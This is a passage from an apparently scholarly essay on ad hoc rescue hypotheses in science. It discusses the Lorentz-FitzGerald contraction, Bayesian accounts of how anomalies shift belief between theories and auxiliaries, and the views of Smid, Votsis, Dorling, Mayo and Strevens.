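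### Explanation and mutual support

Smid defines ad hocness without appealing to coherence. In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, a solution is ad hoc if it does not diagnose the problem, that is, explain how it arose, or if no good explanation backs the solution, provided that it is reasonable to demand both. Saying that the deadly French bread contained a poison gives an explanation everybody accepts, since poisons harm people, but the diagnosis is vague. Saying that it contained ergot is more specific, but a person who has never heard of ergot will want to know why that matters. Smid prefers to say that the bread contained ergot and that ergot is a poison.

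By this definition, dark matter resembles the unspecified poison. Everyone agrees that matter attracts other matter, but nobody knows what dark matter is. MOND is the specific claim that the usual law fails below a certain acceleration, but Milgrom had no accepted explanation of why it should.

Unlike Schindler, Smid does not think it enough that a rescue follows from an accepted theory, because a theory can imply something without explaining it. Smid's definition also applies outside science, whereas Schindler's covers only rescues from observations. In set theory, for example, the assumption that every description picks out a set leads to contradictions. A mathematician could add "except where this leads to a contradiction", but that exception, though perfectly general, would not explain what had gone wrong.

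Smid's account doesn't remove the problem of differing backgrounds. The healer's patient has a diagnosis, that poisons are leaving her body, and her community has an explanation to support it. Whether her solution is ad hoc depends on whether that explanation is good. Smid has no full theory of what makes an explanation good, but allows that one might add Schindler's requirement that it cohere with the relevant background theories. He also expects people to disagree about which explanations it is reasonable to demand. For example, a chemist will ask why ergot is poisonous, while a historian may be content to know that it is.

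Votsis gives up on defining "ad hoc", because people's intuitions about it conflict, and instead measures a related fault he calls monstrousness. A hypothesis is monstrous to the extent that its parts don't support one another. Two parts are connected if they share some true content, if the truth of something one implies changes the probability of something the other implies, or if together they imply a further basic fact that neither implies alone. Newton's theory and the hypothesis of Neptune are connected because together they imply how Uranus will move, whereas "the poisons are leaving" and "it will snow on Friday" are unconnected. Votsis's score is the number of unconnected pairs of parts divided by the total number of pairs, counted over every way of dividing up the hypothesis. He suspects that almost every hypothesis scores above zero.

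The measure is meant to keep evidence for one part of a hypothesis from supporting parts unconnected with it. If someone says that an angry Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts, a thunderbolt confirms that the sky sometimes lights up, but not that Zeus exists. A rescue properly connected with a worldview can therefore gain support from evidence for the worldview, but without such evidence the connection gives it no support.

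Votsis's probabilities are meant to be real frequencies or physical tendencies, so no community's beliefs affect the score. But people often don't know these probabilities, and Votsis admits that the measure cannot be applied in practice as it stands. He suggests checking the logical relations between the parts instead, but this gives only hints. To score the healer's explanation properly, someone would have to know how often poisons really leave the body through the skin, and a patient and a doctor who both knew that would already mostly agree.

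## The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

Popper's example of an unacceptable auxiliary hypothesis was the idea that objects get slightly shorter when they move through the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. The Irish physicist George FitzGerald proposed it in 1889, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed it independently in 1892, to reconcile a theory of light with an experiment that seemed to contradict it. Lorentz later suggested that people would have found the hypothesis less ad hoc if he had said more about how well it fitted that theory.

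### The experiment of 1887

Janssen and Stachel (2004), in *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, explain why many physicists thought that the Earth moves through the ether without dragging it along. An astronomer has to tilt a telescope slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion, much as a person walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forwards. The tilt is easy to explain if starlight travels through a motionless ether. George Gabriel Stokes tried to explain it with an ether that the Earth carries along, but Lorentz showed in 1886 that Stokes's assumptions contradicted one another.

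In the 1890s Lorentz built a theory of electricity and light in which the ether never moves and affects matter only by acting on the charged particles in matter. His theory explained why many experiments had failed to detect effects proportional to v/c, where v is the Earth's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. But it still implied effects proportional to v²/c². The Earth goes round the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is about one part in 100 million.

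The American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had already looked for an effect of this size. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), they tested the hypothesis that the ether is at rest. They split a beam of light in two and sent the halves back and forth along two equal arms at right angles. When the halves met again, they formed bright and dark bands called fringes. The apparatus sat on a stone slab floating in mercury so it could turn smoothly, and extra mirrors lengthened each path to about 22 metres.

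Suppose that one arm, of length l, points in the direction of the Earth's motion. Relative to the apparatus, light moves along it at c − v in one direction and c + v in the other, so the round trip takes

l/(c − v) + l/(c + v) = (2l/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²).

Light in the other arm has to cross the ether slightly diagonally, which reduces its speed relative to the apparatus to √(c² − v²). Its round trip takes

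(2l/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The first trip takes about (l/c) × (v²/c²) longer. Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, so the fringes should shift by 2lv²/λc² of the fringe spacing, where λ is the wavelength of the light. With l at 11 metres and λ at about 0.55 thousandths of a millimetre, the expected shift is 0.4 of the spacing.

Lorentz wrote in *Attempt at a Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Bodies* (1895) that the largest shift Michelson and Morley found was 0.02 of a fringe, and that even this might be observational error. Michelson and Morley concluded that the Earth's speed relative to the ether was probably less than a sixth of its speed round the Sun. There was a remote chance that the Sun's own motion had cancelled the Earth's at the time. They planned to rule this out by repeating the experiment every six months, but never did.

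### How much a moving object would have to shrink

FitzGerald and Lorentz kept the motionless ether and gave up the assumption that the arms stay the same length when the apparatus turns. If the arm that points in the direction of motion shrinks from l to l√(1 − v²/c²), the round trip along it takes

(2l/c) × √(1 − v²/c²)/(1 − v²/c²) = (2l/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

which is exactly the time for the other arm.

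The shrinkage is only about one part in 200 million. Lorentz calculated that it would shorten the Earth's diameter by about 6.5 centimetres and a metre rod by five millionths of a millimetre. He thought only the interference of light could reveal such small changes. But using it to compare two rods at right angles would repeat Michelson's experiment, in which the shrinkage and the delay cancel out. In 1895, then, the hypothesis seemed to have no independent test.

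The experiment required only that the ratio of an object's length to its width change by the right amount. As Lorentz pointed out, the object could get shorter, get wider, or do a bit of both.

### The argument from molecular forces

Lorentz had a reason to think that motion might change an object's shape, and he gave a version of it in his first paper on the subject, *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether* (1892). The size and shape of a solid body depend on the forces between its molecules. If those forces act through the ether, as he believed electric and magnetic forces do, motion through the ether will probably change them, and the body will settle into a slightly different shape. In 1895 he concluded that there was no theoretical objection to the hypothesis.

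This makes some change of shape likely but does not determine its size or direction, so Lorentz added a more exact argument. He had already worked out how motion through the ether alters the forces between electric charges. A set of charges that is in balance at rest will also be in balance when moving if it is shorter by the factor √(1 − v²/c²) in the direction of motion and just as wide as before. If molecular forces obey the same law, a moving solid must shrink by exactly the amount that Michelson and Morley's result requires. The argument also implies that the solid gets shorter without getting wider, which the experiment had left open.

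But Lorentz admitted that this depends on an assumption "for which, however, there is no reason", namely that molecular forces obey the same law. He also ignored the constant motion of molecules. Janssen and Stachel add that, about half a century earlier, Samuel Earnshaw had proved that electrostatic forces alone cannot hold a set of charges in a stable arrangement. Something else must help to hold a solid together, and Lorentz had no theory of what that was.

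The ether theory was compatible with the contraction, and if molecular forces travel through the ether, it made some change of shape likely. It entailed the contraction only with the unsupported assumption.

Still, the agreement between the two numbers gives the hypothesis some support. Lorentz could not adjust the electrostatic calculation to get the factor he wanted, because it followed from the accepted equations of electricity and magnetism. He could choose only whether to extend the result to other forces, and the simplest extension gave the right answer. Janssen and Stachel call this striking, though they think it is at best a plausibility argument.

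### The letter to Einstein

In a 1915 encyclopedia article, Albert Einstein called it highly unsatisfactory to explain negative results with ad hoc hypotheses like the contraction. Lorentz (1915) objected in a letter that January, a draft of which survives in one of his notebooks. He wrote that without a general theory, one can also take pleasure in explaining a single fact, as long as the explanation is not forced. He said his and FitzGerald's was not forced because it was "the only possible one". He thought it would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed more that the contraction follows from extending the law of electrostatic forces to other forces.

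He added a note admitting that he had thought of this argument only after he had found the hypothesis.

The admission is evidence about Lorentz's motives, but it does not affect whether molecular forces travel through the ether. It is still a reason for some caution, because someone who knows in advance what number an argument has to produce may too easily accept one that produces it. This is roughly Lipton's worry about fudging. Lorentz seems to have resisted the temptation fairly well, since he told his readers in 1895 which step had no support. He had also published the general idea about molecular forces alongside the contraction hypothesis in 1892, so physicists never had to judge the hypothesis without it.

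Einstein (1915) replied on 23 January that he had put the articles together in a hurry and asked Lorentz not to weigh every word. He did not address the argument about molecular forces.

### Tests of the contraction

Physicists soon found independent tests of the contraction hypothesis, although Lorentz had seen none in 1895 and Popper thought there were none. Glass squeezed in one direction becomes doubly refracting, splitting a ray of light in two, so if motion through the ether squeezes glass, it might have the same effect. *On Double Refraction in Matter moving through the Aether* (Brace, 1904) describes an earlier search by Lord Rayleigh as a test of the hypothesis. Neither Rayleigh nor Brace found any double refraction due to the Earth's motion. Morley and Dayton Miller also repeated the 1887 experiment with wooden arms, to see whether the contraction depends on the material, and again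 found no regular movement of the fringes. This agreed with Lorentz's argument, which applies to any solid.

The contraction alone could not explain the missing double refraction. It also would not have hidden the Earth's motion in an experiment that Alfred Liénard proposed in 1898, which would repeat Michelson and Morley's with a transparent substance in the arms. Lorentz expected a negative result there too, so in papers of 1899 and 1904 he assumed that motion through the ether changes forces of every kind, increases the mass of particles and slows their oscillations, all by definite amounts. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had criticised him for adding a hypothesis whenever an experiment needed one, and in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with Any Velocity* (1904) Lorentz agreed that this was "somewhat artificial". He meant the new theory to deal with all such experiments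 at once.

A later experiment shows how much the contraction hypothesis differed from this theory. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike used an apparatus with arms of unequal length, l₁ and l₂. If moving objects shrink and nothing else changes, the round trips differ by

2(l₁ − l₂)/√(c² − v²).

With contraction alone, the difference in light's travel time along interferometer arms of unequal length still depends on v, the Earth's speed through the ether. That speed should change as the Earth turns and goes round the Sun, so the fringes should drift over days and months. In 1932 Kennedy and Thorndike reported no such drift.

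This refuted the 1895 hypothesis, taken on its own. But in Lorentz's 1904 theory, the particles that produce the light also oscillate more slowly when they move, by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). The position of the fringes depends on the time difference multiplied by the frequency of the light. Motion increases the time difference and lowers the frequency in the same proportion, so the fringes stay where they are.

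### Popper's concession

Popper made his charge in 1934, two years after Kennedy and Thorndike published their result. In 1959 Grünbaum pointed out that their experiment had tested and refuted the hypothesis. Popper conceded that the hypothesis was independently testable and so was not ad hoc in that sense. According to Schindler, Popper still considered it less testable than Einstein's theory and therefore more ad hoc, though he thought Einstein's theory was also ad hoc to some degree.

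With this reply, Popper kept the comparison with special relativity but gave up his original complaint. A physicist who found the hypothesis suspicious in 1895 could not have been comparing it with a theory Einstein published ten years later. If "testable" means testable with the methods available at the time, however, Popper was nearly right about 1895 but wrong about 1902, when Rayleigh did his experiment.

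Schindler, by contrast, cites Holton's remark that nobody at the time treated the new predictions as tests that would decide whether to accept the contraction, and infers that physicists were not complaining about a lack of independent evidence. Rayleigh and Brace did treat the predictions as tests, so the remark is hard to accept as it stands. But Holton could still be right that a successful prediction would not have removed the complaint. If Rayleigh had found double refraction, physicists would have had more reason to believe that moving objects shrink, but they would not have understood why any better.

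### Did Lorentz derive the contraction?

Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the contraction was not ad hoc, because Lorentz had derived it from the hypothesis that molecular forces behave like electric ones. Zahar thought this hypothesis plausible, since both forces are states of the same ether. Leplin found some support for Zahar's argument among physicists. Two textbooks, from 1924 and 1969, seem to treat Lorentz's account of molecular forces as making the contraction less ad hoc.

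The historian Michel Janssen replied that Lorentz had given only a plausibility argument. The mathematics is sound given Lorentz's assumptions, so the disagreement is about whether those assumptions were good enough for the result to count as a derivation. Janssen seems right, since Lorentz said he had no reason for one of them, and Earnshaw's theorem counts against another.

Schindler accepts Janssen's criticism and concludes that Lorentz had theoretical reasons for the contraction, but not good ones. In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Smid reaches a similar verdict and notes Lorentz's caution. Lorentz called the assumption about molecular forces bold in 1892, and in 1904 he wrote that it was in itself neither plausible nor inadmissible. In *The Theory of Electrons* (1909), he still wrote only that the ether transmits these forces "in all probability".

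Janssen does not think that Lorentz's 1904 theory was ad hoc by any of the usual criteria, but he finds another fault with it. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, his 2002 paper on Lorentz and Einstein, explains that the equations for electric and magnetic fields are Lorentz invariant, which means roughly that they keep the same form when one replaces lengths and times by the shortened lengths and slowed times of a moving system. To account for the negative results, Lorentz had to assume that the laws governing matter have this property too. His theory gave no reason for this, so the agreement between the two sets of laws was an unexplained coincidence. Schindler thinks that people who called the contraction ad hoc were objecting to this coincidence.

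### What Einstein supplied

In 1905 Einstein published the special theory of relativity, which assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed for light. It follows that people moving relative to one another measure different lengths and times. A rod moving past an observer at speed v has length l√(1 − v²/c²) for that observer. This is Lorentz's formula, but v is now the rod's speed relative to the observer, and the ether plays no part.

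Special relativity explains Michelson and Morley's result without a rescue hypothesis. They were at rest relative to their apparatus, so neither arm was contracted in their frame, and light took the same time along both because it travelled at the same speed. Smid notes that it is unclear whether Einstein knew of the experiment when he wrote the 1905 paper.

Einstein's theory also removes the coincidence that the laws of matter and of electricity are both Lorentz invariant. It treats the invariance as a property of space and time, in which all physical processes take place. The changes in length, mass and frequency that Lorentz had to introduce one by one, as exceptions to Newton's mechanics, are normal behavior in Einstein's mechanics.

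In his 1915 letter Lorentz worried that deriving the contraction in this way might make it seem unreal. He compared it to the expansion of a heated rod and thought changes in molecular forces could explain both. Einstein answered that the contraction is real, in that rods and clocks can measure it, but does not exist for an observer moving with the rod. Lorentz never gave up the ether. He wrote in 1909 that Einstein simply postulated what Lorentz had deduced "with some difficulty and not altogether satisfactorily".

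This rescue ended differently from either of Le Verrier's. Physicists kept the formula and gave up the theory it was introduced to save. Lorentz's guess about molecules also turned out better than he had reason to expect. The forces that hold solids together are mainly electromagnetic, though explaining their stability requires quantum mechanics.

### Verdicts on the case

The table gives the verdict that follows from each account on the hypothesis as Lorentz stated it in 1895.

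| Account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popper, after his concession | more ad hoc than relativity | It is testable, but less so than relativity |
| Lakatos | ad hoc₂, or nearly | It made new predictions, but most of those that physicists tested failed |
| Independent evidence | ad hoc | Only Michelson and Morley's result supported it |
| Coherence | ad hoc | The ether theory gave some reason to believe it, but not a good one |
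| Smid | ad hoc | It shows how the negative result arose, but no good explanation supports it |
| Scott | partly ad hoc | The theory and the evidence entail a change of shape, but not a contraction |

Scott calls a rescue ad hoc if scientists accept it because of contrary evidence, although the core of the theory, its auxiliary hypotheses and the evidence do not together entail it. If the ether is at rest and the Earth was moving through it in 1887, Michelson and Morley's result entails that one arm changed its length relative to the other. This is presumably what Lorentz meant by the only possible explanation. The result does not entail that the arm pointing in the direction of motion got shorter, so he needed the argument about molecular forces to reach that conclusion.

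Schindler holds that Newton's theory and the motion of Uranus together gave good reason to believe in Neptune. By the same reasoning, the theory of a motionless ether and Michelson and Morley's result together gave good reason to believe that moving objects change shape. The ether theory was well supported in 1895, as Newton's was in 1846. Schindler could answer that Newton's theory explained how a planet would disturb Uranus, whereas Lorentz's theory could explain why a rod would shrink only with an added assumption about molecules. This is a fair answer, but it relies on having an explanation of the rescue rather than a reason to believe it, which is closer to Smid's view.

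The accounts disagree more clearly about Lorentz's 1904 theory. It correctly implied how an electron's mass increases with its speed, and by the 1910s most physicists agreed that experiments on fast electrons confirmed this. If independent evidence is all that matters, Lorentz's rescue, in its final form, was therefore no longer ad hoc. Yet physicists preferred Einstein's theory, and a lack of evidence for Lorentz's cannot explain why, since the two theories, fully worked out, imply the same results for every experiment. Part of the reason is probably that Lorentz's theory did not explain why the laws of matter and of light agree. This is the best support the case gives to the coherence account.

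## How much credibility fit adds, and what it costs

Popper, Lakatos and Schindler disagree about whether a rescue like Lorentz's should get credit for fitting other beliefs, but none of them measures how much credit a fit deserves. Philosophers who want a measure usually use probabilities. They represent a person's degree of belief as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). They can then work out how far an anomaly should lower someone's belief in a main hypothesis when a rescue is available.

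### Bayes' rule

Suppose the healer who sold the woman her pills also claims to cure warts by touch. Call this claim h. One of his neighbours finds it unlikely but not absurd, and gives it a probability of P(h) = 0.2. This is her prior probability, the one she holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. Some doctors then run a trial in which they watch the healer touch some warts and leave others alone. The warts he touched clear up no more often than the rest. Call this null result e.

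Suppose that if the healer can cure warts, the trial had a 5% chance of missing it, and that if he can't, it had a 5% chance of making it look as if he could. The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true is called a likelihood. If h is the hypothesis that he can cure warts and e is the trial's negative result, then P(e|h) = 0.05 and P(e|not-h) = 0.95, where the upright line means "given".

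To see what the neighbour should now believe, imagine 1,000 healers who all make this claim, 200 of them truthfully. About 10 of the 200 will get a null result, and so will about 760 of the other 800. Only 10 of the 770 null results come from real healers, so her belief that this one is real should fall to 10/770, or about 0.013. This is her posterior probability. The general rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman:

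P(h|e) = P(h)P(e|h) / [P(h)P(e|h) + P(not-h)P(e|not-h)].

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The neighbour started with odds of 1 to 4 that the healer had power. A null result is 19 times as likely if the healer has no power, so the odds become 1 to 76.

Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, mentions two kinds of argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. People whose degrees of belief break these laws can lose money on a set of bets whatever happens, and their beliefs are less accurate than they could be. He adds that the arguments for changing one's beliefs by Bayes' rule are more controversial.

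### A power that fails when watched

The healer's supporters reply that his power fails when doctors watch. Call this rescue a. They hold that watching spoils every cure, including the lucky ones, so if he has the power and a is true, a null result is certain. If he has the power and a is false, its probability is still 0.05. The overall likelihood is an average of the two, weighted by how probable a is if he has the power:

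P(e|h) = P(a|h)P(e|h and a) + P(not-a|h)P(e|h and not-a).

The neighbour has no particular reason to think that such a power would be shy, so she sets P(a|h) at 0.1. Then P(e|h) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and her belief in the power falls from 0.2 to about 0.04. The rescue has helped a little, since without it her belief would have fallen to 0.013.

Wilcox calls the general pattern the likelihood-prior trade-off. The power and the rescue together make the null result much more likely than the power alone does. But their joint prior probability is only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, because both must be true. In Wilcox's experience, people sometimes ignore this reduction in prior probability so long as the rescue might be true.

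Suppose the healer's community believes that cures come from a subtle energy, which scatters in the presence of doubters. A member of the community who also starts with P(h) = 0.2 might set P(a|h) at 0.9. Then P(e|h) = 0.905, and belief in the power falls only from 0.2 to 0.19. Both people saw the same trial and followed Bayes' rule.

These figures give a rough meaning to the three grades of fit. If an auxiliary is merely compatible with someone's background beliefs, P(a|h) can be anything above zero. If those beliefs make the auxiliary likely, P(a|h) is high. If they entail it, and the person is certain of them, P(a|h) is 1. The hypothesis and auxiliary together are then as probable as the hypothesis alone, which is the main exception to Wilcox's trade-off.

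### When the worldview itself is in doubt

Few people are certain of a worldview. Suppose a third person gives the theory of subtle energy a probability of 0.3, and thinks its truth has no bearing on whether the healer has his power. This person would set P(a|h) at 0.9 if the theory is true and at 0.1 if it isn't, for a weighted average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. After the null trial, belief in the power falls from 0.2 to about 0.09, so the worldview helps somewhat, but less than half of the original belief is left.

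The result depends on the assumption that the two questions are unconnected. People often believe in healers because of a theory like this one. Suppose the third person thinks the healer has an even chance of having the power if the theory is true, and only about a 7% chance if it isn't. The overall probability is still 0.2, but the probability of the subtle energy theory, given that the healer has the power, is now 0.75. That makes P(a|h) 0.7, and the null trial lowers belief in the power only to about 0.16. So a worldview protects a claim better when it is also the reason for believing the claim. The drawback is that the claim now depends on the worldview, so evidence against the subtle energy will also count against the healer.

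Evidence about the auxiliary can also come from outside the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* compares what a hypothesis gains from a favourable auxiliary with what it loses if other evidence counts against that auxiliary. The excuse that cures fail when watched makes the null result 20 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.05 to 1. But medicines generally work no matter who is in the room. If such evidence makes it 100 times as probable that cures work in front of anyone as that they fail when watched, the excuse loses more than it gains and hardly helps the healer's supporters.

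### What the protection costs

The doctors might have found that the touched warts did clear up more often. For someone with no excuse in mind, that result would have been 19 times as likely if the healer had the power as if he didn't. The neighbour who sets P(a|h) at 0.1 gives a positive result a probability of 0.855 if the healer has the power and 0.05 if he doesn't, a ratio of about 17 to 1. For the member of the community who sets P(a|h) at 0.9, the probabilities are 0.095 and 0.05, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1.

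| P(a|h) | Belief in the power after a null trial | How far a positive trial would have favoured the power | Belief after a positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 19 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 17 to 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.34 | 0.09 | 12.5 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.32 |

In every row, the beliefs after the two possible results average 0.2, the original belief, when weighted by how probable each result seemed beforehand. So nobody can lose less confidence from failure without also gaining less from success. Popper similarly complained that some rescues reduce what a theory forbids, but here the loss is gradual. The community member rules out neither result and still learns something from the trial, though very little.

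This drawback is easy to overlook because someone who offers the excuse after a null trial has no positive trial to explain. But anyone who would have counted a success in the healer's favor cannot also hold that his power nearly always fails when watched.

A rescue may also undermine older evidence. Suppose the neighbour gave the healer's power a probability as high as 0.2 because she had seen warts disappear after he touched them in front of a crowd. If the power fails when watched, those cures must have been luck or something else, and she should not have counted them as evidence. This problem is common, because the evidence for a main hypothesis has often depended on the auxiliary hypothesis that someone now wants to drop.

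The healer's supporters can limit the damage by saying when the power should work. If it fails only when he knows that doctors are watching, the doctors could photograph his patients' warts without telling him and compare the photographs later. A positive result would again favour the power by 19 to 1, even for someone who is sure of the excuse, and a null result would lower the community member's probability for the power from 0.19 to about 0.01. If the supporters answer that the energy scatters whenever anyone could ever find out, they lose this chance to gain evidence too.

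### The figure has to come first

P(a|h) must be the value a person had, or would have had, before learning about the anomaly. After the null trial, the neighbour should think that if the healer has the power, it probably fails when watched. The rule gives this a probability of 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69. This is a reasonable belief, but she can't put 0.69 back into the formula as though she had held it before the trial. If she did, she would conclude that the trial had lowered her belief in the power only to 0.16, when the right answer is 0.04. She would be using the null result twice, first to make the excuse likely and then to test the power with the excuse already in place.

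The mistake is tempting because the excuse does become more credible, and after a while it may feel like something everyone always knew. Wilcox suggests imagining what believers would have said if asked before they learned of the evidence. How they acted at that time can be a better guide. If the healer's supporters invited the doctors, told their friends to come and expected a success, then P(a|h) was low for them, whatever they say now about subtle energy.

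The rule is harder to apply when nobody had thought of the rescue. Hartmann points out that standard Bayesian theory assumes that people already have probabilities for whatever they may come to consider. But a new theory may not have occurred to anyone. Some philosophers put it in the "catch-all", the claim that the old theory is false in some way, but this doesn't tell us what probability the new theory itself should have. The same problem arises for a new rescue. People can still ask how likely it would have seemed given what they already believed, and their worldview may help them answer. But they are guessing what they would have thought, and people who want to save a belief have a reason to guess high.

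### The Moon and Newton

The healer does badly partly because his doubters already expected a null result. Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) discusses a case in which the rival theories were no better off than the theory in trouble.

The Moon appears to speed up very slowly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied the observed acceleration, and astronomers took this as a triumph. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up the assumption that the length of the day wasn't changing enough to affect the Moon's apparent speed. If something such as tidal friction was lengthening the day, the Moon would seem to speed up. Tidal friction does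 in fact slow the Earth's rotation.

Dorling argued that astronomers were rational to count the agreement in Newton's favour and then refuse to count the disagreement against him, though this could look like prejudice. Using estimates of what a typical astronomer would have believed, he gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth's rotation 0.6. If both were true, the anomaly could not occur. If the assumption was false, the anomaly was equally easy to explain whichever theory of gravity was right. The remaining possibility was that the assumption was true and some rival to Newton's theory explained the anomaly. Dorling estimated that rivals able to explain it accounted for only about a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability.

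The four combinations then have these weights:

- Newton right, assumption true: 0.54 × 0 = 0
- Newton right, assumption false: 0.36 × 1 = 0.36
- Newton wrong, assumption true: 0.06 × 1/50 = 0.0012
- Newton wrong, assumption false: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

The total is 0.4012. Cases where Newton's theory is true account for 0.36 of this, so the anomaly lowers the theory's probability only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.897. Cases where the auxiliary assumption is true account for 0.0012, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

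It might seem that Newton's theory escapes only because it started ahead. But Dorling also tried the calculation with the two priors exchanged, 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption. The theory falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067. If the theory starts at 0.9 and the assumption at 0.99, they end at 0.75 and 0.165. (The fall from 0.9 to 0.75 is bigger than it looks, since it reduces the odds on the theory to a third of what they were. Dorling recommends watching the odds for this reason.)

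The fiftieth protected Newton's theory, and Dorling had physical reasons for it. Most rival theories, like Newton's, have equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they do not produce a steady speeding-up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but Laplace had shown that for an appealing class of them the effect would be far too large unless gravity moved enormously faster than light.

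Dorling contrasted this with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose, his followers could say that workers had more power than he had thought, or that employers had read his book and treated workers better. Nearly every rival theory had led people to expect rising standards, so the failure was serious for Marx's theory however good the excuse. The healer is in the same position, because a null result is what someone who thinks the healer has no power would expect.

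### Mayo's objection

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argues that calculations like Dorling's don't solve Duhem's problem of what to blame when a prediction fails, though many philosophers who use Bayes' rule think they do. She compares the calculation to a homework exercise in which the student knows that astronomers blamed the auxiliary and has to find probabilities that lead to this answer. Someone whose degrees of belief in the theory and the auxiliary were swapped would blame the theory. So the calculation shows how people with certain opinions should change their minds, but not who was right. In Mayo's view, Duhem's problem then becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities.

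She also doubts the numbers. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for every other theory, including those nobody has thought of. And to estimate how probable the anomaly seemed, we must imagine how astronomers would have bet on it before they knew about it.

Mayo instead asks whether each hypothesis has passed a severe test, roughly one it would probably have failed if it were false. Astronomers had only weak evidence for the assumption that the tides and similar influences were negligible. They could not rule out that it was wrong, so condemning Newton's theory would have been an unreliable procedure. But she thinks the anomaly by itself didn't show that the assumption was false either. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies that it was practically refuted, and she thinks refuting it would take positive evidence that tidal friction was responsible.

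Laudan (1997), in *How About Bust?*, agrees that the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem does not solve it. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesian methods, also denies that the treatment is a solution, though Mayo quotes him as calling it an illuminating way to represent the problem.

Mayo is right that arithmetic cannot tell us which probabilities to start with. This matters a great deal for rescues that fit a worldview, because the community member and the neighbour disagree about those starting probabilities. But her exchange of the theory and the auxiliary damages Dorling's argument less than it seems to. His own variations show that exchanging the priors alone does not move the blame. To blame Newton's theory, someone would also have to hold that plausible rivals explained the Moon's motion, which astronomers could check by doing the mathematics. Dorling's figure of 0.003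 is more open to challenge, because it depends on leaving very little room for unknown theories. An astronomer who took those theories more seriously would have been less confident that the tides were to blame.

In the healer's case, severe testing amounts to much the same thing as demanding independent evidence. The secret comparison of patients' warts would test the excuse severely, but the original trial does not. Mayo's approach leaves out how confident the neighbour should be before that comparison is made.

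### Glorious and desperate rescues

Michael Strevens tried in 2001 to say more generally how blame should fall. Let h be the main hypothesis and b the old auxiliary, which the defender is about to replace. (For the healer, b is the assumption that his power works in front of anyone.) Together h and b imply that the anomaly e will not occur. Strevens assumes that e affects the probability of h only by showing that h and b are not both true. The new probability of h is therefore the old probability that h is true and b false, divided by the old probability that at least one of them is false:

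P(h|e) = P(h)(1 − P(b|h)) / (1 − P(h and b)).

The new probability of h is always lower than P(h), unless h was already certain or b had no chance of being true if h was. The drop is small if h was very probable and large if b was very probable. Swapping h and b gives the formula for b, so the less credible of the two tends to lose more probability.

Suppose astronomers gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.95 and, independently, gave 0.6 to the assumption that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. After the anomaly, the theory's probability falls to 0.88 and the assumption's to 0.07. Most of the probability that the assumption loses goes to the few alternatives that, with Newton's theory, imply what Uranus was doing. This explains how an unseen planet in one particular orbit, which nobody would have bet on earlier, could become almost as certain to John Herschel as if someone had seen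 it. Strevens uses the term "glorious" for such a rescue, in which the main hypothesis loses little and the new auxiliary gains a lot.

In a desperate rescue, defenders keep the main hypothesis even though it was much less probable than the auxiliary. We might assign a probability of 0.01 to Velikovsky's theory that Venus nearly hit the Earth, and 0.95 to the assumption that whole peoples do not forget such an event. When records of the event turn out to be missing, the theory's probability falls to about 0.0005, while the assumption's hardly changes.

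Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had already attributed people's incredulity at some rescues to the implausibility of the new auxiliary. Strevens thinks this explanation is at best incomplete. Neptune's orbit was also implausible before the calculations, and Wilcox reports that Strevens suggests in passing that a rescue may be more glorious the less probable the new auxiliary was at first. Strevens thinks the important comparison is between the main hypothesis and the auxiliary that the rescue replaces.

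Velikovsky could have made the same calculation with his own numbers. If he was as sure of his theory as astronomers were of Newton's, and thought collective amnesia fairly likely, as a psychoanalyst might, his rescue was glorious by the formula. Unlike his, the astronomers' 0.95 rested on a century and a half of successful predictions, but the formula takes both figures as given.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks. With Dorling's priors, Strevens's formula gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.78 after the anomaly, compared with Dorling's 0.897, and gives the assumption about the Earth's rotation 0.13, compared with Dorling's 0.003. The formula leaves out that most rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the Moon's motion either. It can also give a theory too high a probability when a rival explains the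 anomaly better than the rescue does, as general relativity did with Mercury.

Strevens's defence is that he meant the analysis only for cases where the anomaly is about as probable given that the main hypothesis is true and the auxiliary false as it is given only that at least one of them is false. He thinks that typical rescues, including Neptune, meet this condition closely enough. That seems fair for the direction of the blame, since his formula and Dorling's both put most of it on the auxiliary. But anyone who uses the formula has to check first that the rivals make the anomaly about as probable as the rescue does, and many disputes are about this.

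### Is an ad hoc hypothesis a bad one?

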